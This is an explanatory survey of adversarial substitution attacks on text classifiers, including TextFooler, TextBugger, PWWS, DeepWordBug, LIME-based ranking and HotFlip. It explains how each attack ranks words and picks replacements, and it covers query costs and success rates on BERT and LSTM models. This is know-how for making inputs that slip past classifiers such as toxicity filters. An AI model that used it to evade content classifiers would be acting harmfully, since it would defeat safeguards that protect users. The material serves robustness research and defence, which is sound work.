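# Word and character substitution attacks on text classifiers: how TextFooler, TextBugger, GBDA and related methods choose what to change

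## What the attacks do and what the attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, comments into toxic and harmless, or news items by topic. An adversarial attack changes a text slightly so that the classifier labels it wrongly, although a human reader would still label it correctly. The classifier under attack is called the target model.

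*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. Typing errors can also change a label. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) altered three words of a damning film review, and the rating from Amazon's commercial sentiment service went from 100% negative to 89% positive. One of the three changes was just a space inside "weak".

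### From words to scores

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token.

Word-level models have a fixed vocabulary and map every word outside it to a single "unknown" entry. Many misspelling attacks depend on that entry. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that there are far more possible strings of letters than words in any dictionary. A typo therefore easily turns an informative word into "unknown", whose embedding is probably very different from the original word's. Character-level models can process any spelling, but typos can fool them too. When Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in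 *HotFlip*, changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, their character-level classifier switched its label from World news (57%) to Science and Technology (95%).

The network computes a confidence score for each label from the embeddings. The scores sum to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, so it is low when the correct label has a high score. The gradient consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text to raise the loss.

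### The goal, stated formally

Write F(X) for the label that the target model assigns to a text X. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler, look for an altered text X′ that meets two conditions:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts. Anyone who can submit texts to the target model can check the first condition with one query, which means submitting one text and receiving the answer. The second condition stands in for the requirement that a human would still give X′ the original label, which no formula captures. Without the second condition, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" would count as a successful attack, even though, as Ebrahimi and colleagues remark, a working classifier ought to change its label in that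 case.

How well the stand-in works depends on the choice of Sim and ε. A common choice for Sim is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Li and colleagues set ε at 0.8. A lower threshold admits more altered texts, so any attack looks more successful.

### Why image attacks do not carry over

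Adversarial examples became well known through images, where making them is comparatively easy. An image is a grid of numbers. The fast gradient sign method, one of the standard image attacks, adds a tiny amount to every pixel or subtracts it, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here ε is the size of the step. The result is still an image, and to the eye it is the same one.

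Image attack methods do not transfer directly to text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can take a small step in embedding space, but the resulting point does not correspond to a word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Li and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method by replacing the resulting point with the nearest real word, and tested it on three classifiers and two sets of film reviews. It succeeded on 25% to 41% of the texts, compared with 80% to 95% for their own attack, TextBugger. The comparison somewhat favours TextBugger, which can misspell words as well as replace them, but the gap is wide. The nearest word is also not always a synonym. Li and colleagues found that "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some embedding tables.

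Text also lacks a good measure of how noticeable a change will be. For images, the largest change to any pixel, or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, is a usable guide to what a viewer will notice. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) observe that inserting "not" changes only one token but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Large edits, however, can leave text readable. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of characters with similar-looking ones, and their six annotators still recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

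### Four parts and a very large search

Morris and colleagues take every attack apart into the same four components:

- a goal, which decides whether the attack has succeeded. Usually any wrong label will do (an untargeted attack); a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label;
- the permitted changes, which the literature calls the transformation: exchanging a word for a neighbour in embedding space, say, or a letter for a lookalike;
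- constraints, which throw out altered texts that stray too far from the original;
- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

TextFooler has an untargeted goal. It replaces words with close neighbours in a set of embeddings designed for finding synonyms. Its constraints require that the new word be close to the old one and the same part of speech, and that the whole sentence keep a minimum similarity to the original. Its search ranks the words by importance and works down the list. These parts can be swapped fairly freely. With a different goal function, the same search, changes and constraints can attack a translation system. Half of the sixteen attacks in the TextAttack library use the same kind of search as TextFooler.

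Some search is unavoidable because of the numbers. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count the possibilities for an attack that replaces words. If a text has W words and each has T candidates, every word can take T + 1 forms, counting the form in which it stays as it is. Multiply these together, take away the one combination in which nothing changes, and the total is

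(T + 1)^W − 1

If ten words in a text each have five candidate replacements, there are 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 possible altered texts. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates per word, so a 20-word review can have about 10^34 variants before the constraints remove any. An attacker who pays for each query or must stay under a service's usage limit can try only a few hundred.

Most attacks first work out which words are worth changing. Suppose a text has ten words, each with five possible replacements. If the prediction depends on only three of those words, 6^3 − 1 = 215 combinations remain, and an attack that settles one word before moving to the next needs to test just 15 replacements. It may, however, miss a combination that would have worked. In practice, this shortcut keeps the number of queries low. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per text against BERT on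 film reviews of about 20 words.

The permitted changes and the constraints together define the search space, the set of altered texts that count as valid. Yoo and colleagues rightly complain that papers announcing a better search method have often changed the search space as well. A looser constraint raises the success rate by itself, so the reader cannot tell whether an improvement came from the search method or the search space.

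### Four levels of access

How an attacker finds the important words depends on what information the target model exposes. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit with fifteen attacks, distinguishes four levels of access.

A gradient-based attack needs the model itself, including its weights, to compute derivatives. Papers call this the white-box setting and call settings with less access black-box. A score-based attack needs only the confidence scores returned with each query. Li and colleagues describe a commercial sentiment service that returned one score each for positive, neutral and negative. The operator can stop returning scores at any time, and *TextDecepter* (2020) gives this as a reason to study attacks in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. Zeng's toolkit lists these label-only attacks under "decision". Without gradients or scores, it is hard to tell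 which words matter, since most single changes leave the label the same. In a blind attack, the attacker receives no output from the target model.

Seven of the fifteen attacks in the toolkit use only the classifier's scores. Its two label-only attacks rewrite whole sentences rather than substituting single words or characters. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) presents a label-only attack that substitutes words. The following table lists it with the other main substitution methods, including DeepWordBug (Gao and colleagues), PWWS (Ren and colleagues), VIPER (Eger and colleagues) and GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (Guo and colleagues).

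| Attack | Access | Unit changed | How it finds positions | How it finds replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradient | Characters; a variant changes words | Picks the edit with the highest estimated rise in loss | Same estimate; the word variant admits only similar words |
| GBDA | Gradient; labels only when used for transfer | Tokens | Optimises all positions at once | Learns a probability for every token in the vocabulary |
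| TextBugger, white-box | Gradient | Words and characters | Derivative of the confidence score for each word | Tries four kinds of misspelling and a similar word; keeps the most damaging |
| TextBugger, black-box | Scores | Words and characters | Ranks sentences, then words by the score change on deletion | As above |
| DeepWordBug | Scores | Characters | Compares scores with and without the word | Swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter |
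| PWWS | Scores | Words | Score change when "unknown" takes the word's place, combined with the effect of its best synonym | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type |
| TextFooler | Scores | Words | Score change on deletion | Neighbours in embedding space, filtered by part of speech and sentence similarity |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Label only | Words | Changes random positions until the label flips, then restores what it can | Synonyms, chosen to bring the text closer to the original |
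| VIPER | Blind | Characters | Changes each character with a fixed probability | Characters that look alike |

TextBugger appears twice because its authors built a version for each setting; only the way of finding important words differs.

GBDA is harder to place in the scheme because it needs gradients but can get them from a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. Guo and colleagues prepared their attack on the language model GPT-2, drew up to 1,000 altered texts for each original, and submitted them to a BERT classifier until one changed the label. This is a transfer attack, and it needs only labels from the target model. Maheshwary and colleagues put transfer attacks in a separate class, which the OpenAttack scheme lacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes a more restricted attacker, who has a surrogate trained on different data from the target, can't query the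 target during preparation, and gets a single attempt.

In the toolkit's own benchmark, attacks with more access to the model did not always succeed more often, although more access should allow a stronger attack, since an attacker who has gradients can ignore them. Zeng and colleagues ran the fifteen attacks against BERT on 1,000 correctly classified sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2, with a limit of 500 queries. TextFooler succeeded on 90% of them, the word version of HotFlip, which uses gradients, on 47%, and VIPER on 27%. HotFlip changed fewer words than TextFooler (8% against 11%), and its texts stayed closer to the originals (a similarity of 0.93 against 0.87). These figures are poor evidence of how much gradients help, because every attack ran with its own default settings, so the attacks also differed in their changes, constraints and search methods.

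### Datasets and measures

The same few English datasets recur throughout this literature. The average lengths are those that Jin and colleagues report.

- MR: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative; 20 words.
- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative; 215 words.
- Yelp: reviews of businesses, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive; 152 words.
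- AG News: news items in four topics (World, Sports, Business, Science and Technology); 43 words.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences derived from image captions, where the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; 8 words.
- MNLI (also MultiNLI): the same task on speech transcripts, fiction and government reports; 11 words.

In the SNLI examples that Jin and colleagues print, the attack leaves the first sentence of the pair alone and changes the second. The second sentence has about eight words, so replacing even one is a large change.

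Papers report the strength of an attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that end up with a wrong label. After-attack accuracy is the target model's accuracy on the test texts once the attack has finished, and it counts as errors the texts that the model got wrong from the start. When the attack touches only texts that the model classified correctly, one follows from the other:

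success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB, which gives their reported success rate of 99.7%. They also report the perturbation rate (the percentage of words changed), the similarity score and the average number of queries. A success rate means little without these measures, because an attack that may rewrite half the text will nearly always succeed.

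Comparing perturbation rates across papers requires care because the papers report different text lengths for the same datasets. Li and colleagues put the average MR review at 32 words, while Jin and colleagues put it at 20. For AG News, Ren and colleagues report 278.6 words and Jin and colleagues report 43, so they can hardly be counting the same thing.

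## Ranking words by removing them and watching the score

An attacker who sees confidence scores can find the influential words in a text by changing each word in turn and measuring how far the original label's score moves. The attacker then sorts the words by influence and works down the list.

The technique comes from research on explaining neural networks. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and recorded how much the likelihood of the correct label changed. "Masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored near the top. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". An attacker has no reason to change such a word, since it already pushes the model towards the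 wrong label.

### Deleting a word or hiding it

Let Y be the label that the target model gives the original text X, and let F_Y(X) be the confidence score for that label. The deletion score of the word w_i is

I(w_i) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w_i)

A large positive value means that the prediction leans heavily on the word. The alternative is to keep the word's place in the sentence and fill it with the "unknown" token:

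R(w_i) = F_Y(w_1 … w_i … w_n) − F_Y(w_1 … unknown … w_n)

DeepWordBug scores a word by replacing it with a fixed stand-in and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Gao and colleagues call this the Replace-1 score, and their reasoning starts from the gradient. An attacker with access to derivatives can estimate the effect of a change by multiplying its size by the derivative, but an attacker without them has to make the change and measure the result. Any word could be replaced by thousands of others, so Gao and colleagues use the same stand-in everywhere to make the scores comparable.

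DeepWordBug's misspellings usually turn a word into "unknown", so the score measures almost exactly the damage the later edit will do to a word-level model. For an attack that inserts synonyms, both scores are only a proxy for that damage.

### DeepWordBug's partial readings

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs process a text in order, one word after another. Gao and colleagues built two further scores on this. The temporal head score reads the text from its start and compares the prediction just after a word with the prediction just before it. The temporal tail score does the same with the end of the text:

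Head(w_i) = F_Y(w_1 … w_i) − F_Y(w_1 … w_{i−1})

Tail(w_i) = F_Y(w_i … w_n) − F_Y(w_{i+1} … w_n)

For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The head score leaves out everything after the word, so Gao and colleagues added the tail score. Their combined score is Head + λ · Tail, where λ sets the weight of the tail score.

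A single pass through a recurrent network yields every head score, but only for someone who can read the network's output after each word. An outsider has to submit each partial text separately, so the combined score takes about 2n queries for a text of n words.

How well the two scores work also depends on the type of network. Averaged over eight datasets, ranking by the tail score cut a word-level LSTM's accuracy by 68% of its original value. Ranking by the head score cut the accuracy of a character-level convolutional network, which doesn't read in order, by 11%, the same as choosing positions at random.

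### TextFooler's two cases

TextFooler deletes words, but Jin and colleagues treat a deletion that changes the predicted label as a special case. If the label stays at Y, the importance score is the plain drop:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the label changes from Y to some other label Z, the rise in Z's score is added:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

Here is an invented example with two labels, for the review "The plot is dull and the acting wooden".

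| Word deleted | Negative | Positive | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| "plot" | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| "wooden" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "dull" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |

With two labels, any probability one label loses goes to the other, so the second case, where deleting a word flips the label, doubles the drop. This doesn't change the order of the words. Only deletions that flip the label take Y's probability below 0.5, so those words already had the largest drops.

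The extra term matters when there are more labels. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a news item scores 0.60 for World, 0.30 for Business and 0.05 for each of two other topics. Deleting "minister" lowers World to 0.40 and spreads the difference over the two minor topics, so World remains the top label and the word scores 0.20. Deleting "ceasefire" lowers World only to 0.45 but raises Business to 0.50. The word scores 0.15 for the drop in World plus 0.20 for the rise in Business, and its total of 0.35 ranks it first. This ranking makes sense because an attack succeeds only when another label overtakes the original one.

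After ranking, TextFooler drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The published algorithm scores every word first, so it uses queries on words it will never change.

### PWWS: asking what a synonym could achieve

A deletion score measures how the classifier's output changes when a word is removed. A synonym attack replaces words instead, and even the best available synonym may do no damage. Ren and colleagues designed PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) to account for both the deletion score and the effect of the best synonym.

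1. For each word, collect candidates from WordNet, a large database of English that groups words by meaning. If the word is a name, add one other name of the same type (a place for a place, say): the most frequent one that never occurs in texts with the correct label.
2. Substitute each candidate into the original text, query the model, and keep the candidate w_i* that lowers the score of the correct label most. Call that reduction the gain: ΔP_i = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X with w_i* in place of w_i).
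3. Replace the word by "unknown" and record the drop in the score. This is the word's saliency, S_i, and it equals DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score.
4. Compute H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_n)).
5. Sort the words by H_i and put in their chosen substitutes one after another, querying each time, until the label changes.

PWWS skips words for which it finds no candidate. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed a film review's classification from positive, at 97% confidence, to negative, at 75%. To apply the rule for names, the attacker needs labelled texts as well as queries, to know which names occur under which label. The replacement names are synonyms only in a loose sense, because a news item about a different city may keep its topic but reports a different event.

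The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. A saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. Usually the ratio is far smaller, so in practice the gain determines most of the order, and the saliency matters mainly when two gains are close. In the invented review, if "dull" and "wooden" have saliencies of 0.50 and 0.35, their weights differ by a factor of only 1.16. If the best synonym for "dull" gains 0.05 and the best for "wooden" gains 0.30, PWWS scores "wooden" about five times as high and replaces it first, whereas TextFooler would start with "dull".

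Changing the order in which words are replaced can avoid many edits. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, Ren and colleagues replaced 14.4% of the words when they ranked them by saliency alone and 3.8% when they used PWWS.

### What the ranking costs

Ranking n words by deletion takes n + 1 queries, one for the full text and one for each deletion. A 20-word review from MR therefore takes 21 queries, and an average IMDB review takes 216. Jin and colleagues report an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, so the ranking accounts for roughly a fifth of TextFooler's total. Against their convolutional network, which can be misled with fewer replacements, the average is 524 queries, and the ranking accounts for about two fifths of them.

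PWWS needs 1 + n + nT queries if each word has T candidates. With ten candidates per word, that is 221 queries for the 20-word review and 2,366 for the IMDB review, all before the first replacement. By then PWWS has already picked its substitutes, so it needs only one more query per replacement. TextFooler tests candidates only for the words it reaches, so it needs far fewer queries on a long text where a few changes suffice. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with candidates from HowNet, another lexical database, the attack used 1,300 queries per text with the PWWS ranking and 364 with the deletion ranking.

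On long documents, TextBugger reduces the number of queries by ranking sentences first and scoring words only in the important ones. The total computation also depends on the size of the target model. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes passages from a large language model's context to see which ones the model's answer depends on. This also takes one pass per removed passage plus one for the full context, which can require orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer when the context is long.

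### Where single-word scores mislead

Deleting a word can produce an unnatural sentence, and a model may lose confidence because the input looks odd, not because of what the word meant. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier's score for the positive label fell from 0.979 to 0.890 when the second comma was blanked out, so the comma appears to contribute a fair amount to the sentiment.

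Their remedy is to fill the gap with plausible tokens. BERT proposes tokens t for the empty place, each with a likelihood p(t), and the score without the word becomes an average over them:

F_Y(X without w_i) ≈ Σ p(t) · F_Y(X with t in place of w_i)

In its original evaluation, averaging the scores over BERT's replacements for a word identified important words better than blanking did. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that test biased, because it also used BERT to replace words. When the words were deleted instead, the averaging method came last of four. Four further evaluations gave no evidence that it beat plain deletion. The paper also pointed out that the method underrates words BERT can easily predict. In "hot air balloons", BERT is almost certain that the word before "air balloons" is "hot", so the average is nearly the original score and "hot" gets an importance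 near zero, however much the classifier relies on it.

For an attacker, Pham and colleagues make the stronger case. Averaging over ten likely tokens takes ten queries per word, while deletion takes one. If deletion scores a comma too high, this does little harm because the attack has no synonyms to replace it with.

Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and boring" and the model scores it 0.97 negative with both words, 0.95 with either one alone and 0.30 with neither (these numbers are also invented). Each word gets a deletion score of only 0.02 and ranks near the bottom, although together they decide the label. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word barely lowers a classifier's accuracy, as one would expect if most texts contain several cues.

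Li, Monroe and Jurafsky saw a similar effect inside word embeddings. One dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, a second dimension took over, and removing both did not reduce performance. For words, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to look for the smallest set whose joint removal changes the label. TextFooler and PWWS rank words only once, at the start, so if the attack replaces "dull", the importance of "boring" rises sharply but its place in the list stays the same.

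A third weakness is that the most influential word may have no usable replacement. Names and many technical terms have no synonyms. TextFooler detects this only when it reaches the word and its candidates fail, while PWWS tests candidates beforehand, which requires those extra queries.

### LIME: removing many words at once

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that varies many words together. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, that imitates the target model in the neighbourhood of one text. It represents each altered text as a row of ones and zeros that records which words are still there, and works in four steps:

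1. Draw a random number of words to keep, then draw the words themselves at random. Repeat this N times.
2. Submit each thinned-out text z and record its score F_Y(z).
3. Give each z a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(X, z)² / σ²). For text, D is the cosine distance, and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g, in which every word present adds a fixed amount to the predicted score, by minimising Σ π(z) · (F_Y(z) − g(z))². A limit on the number of words with non-zero amounts keeps the result short.

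The amounts in g serve as importance scores. Different samples leave out different combinations of words, so redundant cues still get credit. In the "dull and boring" example, a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally gives each word a score of (0.02 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.335, whereas deleting one word at a time gave 0.02. LIME's distance weighting would lower this score somewhat, because the text without both words is further from the original and so counts less.

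LIME also has drawbacks. If the target model is strongly non-linear even close to the text, no set of fixed amounts per word describes it well, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The samples are also further from normal text than in single-word deletion, since on average half the words are missing. With LIME, filling the gaps realistically does seem to help. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill them, LIME improved on tests that retrain the classifier without the top-ranked words, though it agreed no better with human judgements of which words matter.

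LIME makes N queries whatever the length of the text, and Ribeiro and colleagues give running times for N = 5,000. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, reduced N to 500 and compared LIME with a score that masks one word at a time. LIME used more queries in all seven paired tests but gave the better overall result in only three, one of them by a very small margin, which makes it a poor choice for an attacker who pays per query.

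PWWS uses only confidence scores, but Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, combine LIME with WordNet synonyms partly because they believe PWWS needs gradients. Their main test used twelve variants of a single text about a company's finances, in which "Poor stability" became "hapless stability" or "short stability". Eleven of the twelve misled a BERT classifier, and one misled RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. This is far too little evidence to judge the ranking by.

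LIME can work with labels alone, which gives it a clear advantage over single-word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues allow F_Y(z) to be 1 for "same label" or 0 for "different label". Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so with only labels, nearly all deletion scores would be zero. Removing half the words changes the label often enough to fit LIME's linear model, which is why the label-only attack LimeAttack uses LIME to rank words.

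## Reading the best change from the gradient: HotFlip

An attacker who has the target model's weights can find out which words matter without deleting them one at a time. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, works backwards through the network from the loss. In a single sweep, called a backward pass, it gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every input number. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model on a text) and one backward pass show how the loss responds to every word of a 215-word film review, whereas ranking the same words by deletion takes 216 queries.

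Some attacks use only the size of the gradient at each word to rank positions, then choose the replacement by another method. HotFlip also uses the gradient's direction to estimate the effect of any particular swap, so it picks the position and the replacement together.

### The size of the gradient at a word

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, needed an attack cheap enough to run during training. They score a word by adding up the absolute values of the derivatives of the loss J with respect to the d numbers in its embedding e_i:

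I(w_i) = |∂J/∂e_i1| + … + |∂J/∂e_id|

When the model splits a word into pieces, they average over the pieces. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting altered texts, instead uses the Euclidean length of the gradient and sums over the pieces, which favours words with many pieces. The white-box version of TextBugger also ranks words by derivatives.

Replacing TextFooler's deletion ranking with the gradient ranking roughly halved its running time when Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. How the gradient ranking affects the success rate depends on the dataset and the source of candidate words. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with neighbours in embedding space as candidates, the attack succeeded on 33.2% of texts with the gradient ranking, using 55 queries each, and on 33.7% with the deletion ranking, using 189.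 With candidates from HowNet, it succeeded on 77.6% with the gradient ranking and 91.9% with the deletion ranking. On the short MR reviews, the gradient ranking did slightly better with both kinds of candidates.

An attack can also use gradient size to narrow down the positions to try. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) attacks a search engine's ranking model by inserting one word related to the query to move a document up the results. The attack picks the 20 positions with the largest gradients, tries the word at each and keeps the best. Against a BERT ranker, it raised 91% of documents on one benchmark, compared with 57% when the word always went at the start.

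A large gradient means that some small change to the word's embedding would raise the loss quickly, but there may be no usable synonym in that direction. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) name this as the method's drawback, because without the direction an attacker cannot predict precisely what a given replacement will do.

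### Estimating the effect of one flip

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive HotFlip's estimate for a model that reads characters. Such a model represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character in question is 1 and all the others are 0. Changing character a at position i to character b therefore means subtracting 1 from the entry for a and adding 1 to the entry for b. Call this change v. Over a short step, the change in a function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step:

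J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J · v

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Only two entries of v differ from zero, so almost everything drops out:

estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

Here x_i(b) is the entry for character b at position i. Suppose the derivative at the last letter of "mood" is 0.7 for "P" and −0.2 for "d" (invented numbers). The estimated rise from writing "mooP" is then 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. The derivative for "P" exists even though the text contains no "P", because the network multiplies every entry, including the zeros, by its character's embedding. A single backward pass therefore gives the derivative for every character at every position, and HotFlip chooses the flip with the largest difference.

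The word version follows from the same formula. A word's one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative for a word's entry equals that word's embedding multiplied by ∇J, which now stands for the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate becomes

estimated rise in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇J

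Take embeddings with only two numbers. The gradient at a word is (0.4, −0.2), and the word's own embedding is (1, 0).

| Candidate | e_new − e_old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 |
| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 |

The first candidate should make the model more certain of the correct label, while the second should push it towards an error. A ranking by gradient size would rank them equally, because the gradient at the position has the same length (about 0.45) whichever word is substituted.

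The formula applies to any loss an attacker can differentiate. *OutFlip* (2021) uses it, with limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate sentences outside the requests that a dialogue system supports. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to replace tokens in a model's written reasoning so that another model trained on that reasoning performs worse.

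### Insertions, deletions and longer sequences

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as sequences of flips. The model gives each word a fixed number of character positions and fills the unused ones with padding. Turning "past" into "pas!t" changes the fourth position from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth position from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding. The estimate for an insertion or deletion is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

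An insertion or deletion near the start of a long word involves many flips, which alone could make its sum large. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the length of the change vector. Each flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so N flips give a length of √(2N). In their experiments, the attack chose a plain flip about 80% of the time and deleted twice as often as it inserted.

Most texts need several changes. HotFlip finds them with beam search, which keeps the b best partial solutions at every step, where b is the beam width:

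1. Run a forward and a backward pass on the original text, estimate every possible change and keep the b best.
2. Run both passes again on each of the b altered texts, because the first change has altered the gradients.
3. Add each new estimate to the total of the sequence that it extends, and keep the b sequences with the highest totals.
4. Repeat for up to r changes, the attacker's budget.

With b = 1, beam search becomes greedy search, which keeps only the best change at each step. With a larger b, it can keep a sequence of changes that scores lower at first but ends with a higher score.

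The search needs on the order of b·r forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible change would take on the order of b·r·L·|V| forward passes, where L is the number of characters in the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character news item, an alphabet of 96, a beam of b = 10 and a budget of r = 20 changes, the search needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with about 3.84 million forward passes for the exact computation.

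### Characters and words compared

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the character version on AG News, against a network that builds word representations from characters and feeds them to an LSTM. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. It was not allowed to produce a word already in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning.

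HotFlip also used a stricter test than usual, counting an attack as successful only when the wrong label reached a set confidence score. Even with a threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of texts. At 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text, so the paper's one-letter examples are unusually easy cases. Greedy search did worse, especially when the threshold was high.

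This is partly because of how the network represents misspelt words. A word-level model would treat them as "unknown", but in this network changing one letter can move a word's representation close to that of an unrelated word. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "loral", made from "local", included "moral" and "coral", and those of "taln", made from "talk", included "tall" and "tale".

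The word version of HotFlip attacked a convolutional network trained on film reviews from SST, with added constraints to protect the meaning. The embeddings of the old and new words needed a cosine similarity above 0.8, and both words had to be the same part of speech. The attack could not replace stop words or swap a word for another form of itself. It produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the texts that the model had classified correctly. One came from a scathing review of the film "Enigma", which conceded only that the title was a good name for a movie. Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the model misclassify the review.

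The gap between 90% and 2% reflects the search space more than the gradients. The character attack can replace a character with almost any other, while few words have a neighbour that passes all the tests. The character attack could also make many more changes. The word version does far better with looser constraints, reaching a 47% success rate against BERT in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark.

The character version of HotFlip can rarely be used on modern classifiers. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that gradients for single characters exist only in character-level models. BERT and similar models read pieces of words, so changing one letter can alter how a word is split and replace several tokens.

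### Why the estimate fails for large jumps

Roth and colleagues list two assumptions behind the estimate: the loss is nearly linear around the text, and all the other words stay fixed. They think that in most cases neither holds. The second assumption matters when an attack uses one backward pass to choose several changes. HotFlip's beam search avoids this by recomputing the gradients after each change.

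The first assumption is harder to avoid because the loss function is curved, and the error from ignoring the curvature grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the true change in loss is the estimate minus 0.3 times the squared distance. The candidate (2, 0.5) has a squared distance of 1.25 from the old word, so its estimated change of 0.3 becomes a true change of −0.075. The swap lowers the loss and helps the model. A nearby candidate at (1.2, −0.1) has an estimate of only 0.10, but its true change is 0.085, so it is the better choice for the attack.

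The estimate even favours distant words, because doubling the distance in a given direction doubles the predicted gain. With text, the attacker cannot simply take a smaller step, and allowing only nearby words leaves few candidates.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured this error by comparing the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with their true ranking in attacks on retrieval models, which find passages that match a question. The gradient's top-ranked token was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Since the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, the gradient works very well for narrowing down the candidates, but it is unreliable for choosing among them.

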